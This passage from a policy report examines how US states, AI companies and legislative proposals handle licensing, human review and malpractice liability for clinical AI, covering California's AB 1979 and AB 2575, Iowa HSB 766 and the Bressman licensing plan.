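| Colorado | Not banned, but nobody may present AI as a therapist | Yes, after review and approval |

Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar therapy bill, SB 903, on 30 September 2026. The bill would have let AI make therapeutic decisions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. Opponents complained that clinicians would have to keep signing off on routine activity, and Newsom agreed that requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions went too far. Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December.

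On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California (2026) stayed neutral on it. From January 2027, clinics and hospitals may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. A clinic would probably break this rule if it copied the later stages of Utah's pilot, in which software renews prescriptions before a doctor reads them. Professional licensing boards can seek a court order to stop unlicensed practice, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

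AB 1979 also requires clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs care. A clinic could give every doctor a button to reject the AI's advice but no time to consider using it. Whether that clinic complies will depend on how strictly the boards interpret "reasonable steps".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

The makers of the leading AI models also require, by contract, that a professional be involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not imply that the AI holds a professional credential. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version that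 banned the "provision" of such advice. The new wording makes it clearer that a person may ask ChatGPT about their own rash, but a company may not sell a rash-diagnosis app with no doctor involved.

OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A separate rule bars customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, insurance, finance and critical infrastructure. The policy does not require the reviewer to hold a licence or specify whether the review must come before the action.

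Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more exact, requiring a qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. These recommendations include diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, recommending a specific investment and deciding an insurance claim. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

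*Anthropic API usage policy*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, gives 12 November 2026 as the date the current version took effect. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* previously limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see. They now also cover an insurer's internal decision about a patient.

Anthropic exempts from review some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying a claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. California's law on insurers likewise does not restrict automatic approvals. Anthropic also exempts the use of a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgment about the individual. A model that refused claims by matching codes against a list, as Cigna's system did, might therefore avoid review.

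Anthropic has different rules for equipment that can injure people, such as a drug pump. The model may act without approval for each step, but a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits such as the maximum dose must come from the equipment or a controller independent of the model, like the built-in limits on an automated insulin pump.

Each company enforces its own terms. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn customers, restrict their access or end it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and customers may appeal. Neither company can easily tell from a model's output whether a doctor read it before the patient did, so a service whose doctors approved everything without reading it could go unnoticed unless somebody complained. Neither policy sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

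Bloomberg Government reports that AI makers also use these terms to shift liability to users. Under Anthropic's policy, the qualified person "remains responsible" for the accuracy of what the patient receives. The terms could also undermine a state's decision to license AI to practise alone, because a company with such a licence could not run its service on Claude, Anthropic's model, without a qualified person reviewing each recommendation. OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions to selected partners.

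### Proposals to license the system

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that regulators license clinical AI much as they license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI sets out the plan, which has roughly five steps:

1. The system passes examinations in each competence it needs.
2. It then works under supervision at accredited health systems, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency.
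3. Its licence lists what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its premises, and can switch the system off.
5. The system retakes updated tests every year, and the board reviews its clinical results.

A new federal board would oversee the scheme. The FDA would assess systems before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle much of the discipline after release.

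The supervised stage would probably reveal more than the examinations, because an exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient may forget to mention a drug. But, as in Utah, the results would depend on how many errors the supervising doctors noticed.

*The AI Clinical Services Act* presents a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants states to compete for AI companies. The bill would license the company that runs the service instead of the software. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence under supervision and would need malpractice insurance and a bond, which is money set aside to cover claims.

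The *Clinical AI Services Act* comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which state legislators and companies draft model laws. It sorts AI systems by autonomy and by the urgency of the patient's condition. At level L2, software carries out treatment under a licensed provider who can intervene. At L3, software diagnoses and prescribes without human supervision of each case. A licensed physician serves as medical director and oversees the company's safety procedures.

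Cicero argues that patients already use consumer apps with no oversight, so the realistic alternative to licensed AI is often an unregulated chatbot. The argument is strong for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. Yet the model act would leave many of these apps unlicensed, because it requires no licence for software that only suggests possible diagnoses or treatments, even directly to a patient, if the condition is chronic or not critical.

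Iowa's version, *House Study Bill 766*, would let companies at L2 and L3 prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances. The licensing board would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the research needed a full ethics review. If the board missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, so it could begin work before the board had finished judging whether its system was safe.

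The Iowa board would have 11 members, and any rule that materially narrowed what licensees may do would need two-thirds of them, or eight votes. Four seats are for people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. Those four could block a restriction even if all seven other members, including the doctor, pharmacist and nurse, supported it. The board would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which may be hard to gather about a new system before it harms someone.

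The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from Rep. David Schweikert's office, reports that the bill's text does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe or whether a physician must review the prescriptions.

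| Proposal | Who would hold the authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The AI system | Journal proposal, November 2025 |
| Cicero Institute | The company running the service | Model bill for states |
| ALEC | The company running the service | Draft submitted by a member, not official policy unless ALEC's board approves it |
| Iowa HSB 766 | The company running the service | 2026 study bill, proposed by a committee chair |
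| Healthy Technology Act | The AI, as a prescriber | Referred to a House committee in January 2025 |

As of April 2026, the federal bill had no cosponsors and had not advanced, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Versions, copies and discipline

A doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination, but a developer can replace a model overnight, so a software licence would have to name the version it covers and define which changes need a new test. If a developer updated its system every month but retook the examination only once a year, 11 of its 12 versions might treat patients untested. Retesting every monthly version on the roughly 3,000 cases needed to support a 0.1% limit on serious errors would take about 36,000 cases a year, so a regulator would need to accept a smaller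 test for minor changes.

Companies may not control these changes. A clinic's software may run on another company's model, which that company may alter or retire. The licence holder would then have to stop offering the service or retest it on a model the holder did not choose.

Copies of one system also share its faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 doctors each treat 1,000 patients a year, and that one doctor in 100 holds a mistaken belief that harms 1% of their patients. Those ten doctors harm ten patients each, or 100 in all. Suppose instead that a single AI system treats the same million patients and has a 1% chance of holding the same belief. The average is still 100 patients harmed a year, but in most years no one is harmed, and in a bad year 10,000 people are.

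This affects how large a bond a state should require. At $50,000 per injury, an average year costs $5 million and a bad one $500 million, so a bond based on the average would pay 1% of the claims in a bad year. One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction can reach every copy, whereas a medical board has to find the ten mistaken doctors separately. But suspending the system would cut off a million patients at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it. A licence could reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep an earlier, tested version ready.

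Boards discipline doctors partly by threatening their livelihood, a threat that has no equivalent for software. Under Bressman's plan, a board could require a patch, put a system on probation or withdraw its licence, and would publish a list of disciplined models. ALEC's draft and the Iowa bill penalise the company through fines and suspension. Each also requires the company to name a responsible official, but that role alone does not count as practising a licensed profession. A company could lose its licence while the people who ran it kept their careers and started another. A state could close this gap by refusing licences to companies led by people whose previous company lost its licence.

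### Approval as a medical device

The FDA route avoids the question of who counts as a practitioner. A manufacturer defines what a device is for and shows that it is safe and effective for that purpose. This works well for insulin pumps, whose task and limits engineers can specify in advance. Penn LDI explains that the FDA's framework for software suits tools from a single manufacturer that do one narrow job, such as classifying lung lesions.

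A general model can interpret a blood test, suggest an antibiotic and answer a patient's questions within a few minutes, so a list of its uses would be long and soon out of date. One company may build the model, another adapt it for medicine and a third supply an add-on, so it may be unclear which of them should answer to the regulator. A developer can avoid both problems by seeking approval for one use at a time, but this is slower and does little about doctors who use an ordinary chatbot for everything else. The device route also relies partly on human review, because the FDA exempts some software whose advice a professional can check.

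ALEC's draft would create a class of licence for services that do not rely on FDA approval, on the theory that they are professional services, not devices. Federal law decides what counts as a device, so a state cannot settle the question by calling a service professional. The Iowa bill partly reflects this limit by restricting its services to what other law permits. Device approval does not authorize software to prescribe, so the federal bill would require both device approval and approval to prescribe.

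Some states that require a professional make exceptions for technology the FDA has authorised. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, Colorado's therapy law exempts providers who use FDA-authorised behavioural health technology that carries a clear disclaimer. California's vetoed SB 903 would have let FDA-cleared AI communicate directly with patients in therapy.

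### Who answers for a mistake

One argument for sign-off is that it gives the patient somebody to hold responsible, even if the reviewer catches no errors. A doctor who approves a prescription owes the patient a duty of care, holds a licence that a board can revoke and usually has malpractice insurance. An injured patient can sue that doctor without first working out which company's software failed.

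Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches how people work with automated systems, described the danger in this arrangement in a 2019 paper on what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, not that the valve had closed. Operators who believed it was shut took much of the blame.

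A doctor who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day could be in a similar position. Elish's argument supports dividing responsibility according to how much control each party had. Reviewers could still be blamed if they had the time and information to catch an error but didn't use them. For example, a board could discipline a doctor who ignored an obvious overdose but not one who missed a laboratory result the software never displayed.

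US courts have decided few malpractice cases about advice from modern AI, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules. A court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and following a computer's advice is not in itself a defence. Rejecting the advice may also count against the doctor. The software's maker may argue that the doctor's failure to reject the advice was a "superseding cause", a later mistake serious enough to relieve the maker of liability.

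Under existing California law, as summarised in the California Legislature's *AB2575*, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Makers and deployers of clinical AI can still argue that a health worker's failure to override the system relieves them of liability. AB 2575 would have removed that defence and barred employers from punishing staff for following or rejecting the AI's advice. National Nurses United, whose California affiliate backed the bill, wanted to stop companies from making a health worker the "scapegoat".

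Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* reports a different objection from the California Hospital Association, that a clinician who wrongly overrode good advice would be "insulated from remedial actions". That is a fair concern about the ban on punishment, but it does not apply to the clause on lawsuits. Under that clause, the patient could still sue the doctor, and the maker would have remained in the case.

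Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he objected to the standard of proof for retaliation claims and to giving medical questions to the labor commissioner. Neither reason concerned the clause on lawsuits, and he urged legislators to revisit the subject. AB 1979 may make the doctor easier to blame, because once the law requires clinics to preserve professionals' independent judgment, an AI maker can argue that the doctor was free to refuse.

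The defence also weakens the maker's reason to improve its product. Suppose, with invented costs, that an AI system gives 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and doctors catch seven of them. The other 13 cause $100,000 of harm each, or $1.3 million in total. The maker could halve the errors for $200,000, which would prevent about $650,000 of harm. If courts always held the doctors solely responsible, the maker would save nothing by halving the errors.

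Malpractice insurance is a practical reason to want a professional involved. It normally covers a doctor's negligent decisions, so a patient harmed by a careless approval can usually be compensated by the insurer, unless the policy excludes AI. A small software company might have no money to pay a claim. The Cicero Institute's insurance and bonding requirements are meant to fill that gap, and a state could impose them whether or not it licensed AI. Patients would then not need a doctor's signature to be compensated, and the case for requiring one would depend on the errors it stopped or the care it encouraged.

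Bressman and his co-authors would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable while a system works under a restricted licence or performs higher-risk functions, and developers liable as it gains autonomy in lower-risk ones. This fits Elish's principle once the software acts alone. It fits less well during supervision, when the clinician would be liable for software that they did not build and may have little time to check. A version of AB 2575 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required that health workers be given specified information about the AI tools. A licence could include that duty and also limit how many patients one clinician may supervise, so that the liable clinician has a realistic chance of stopping a mistake.
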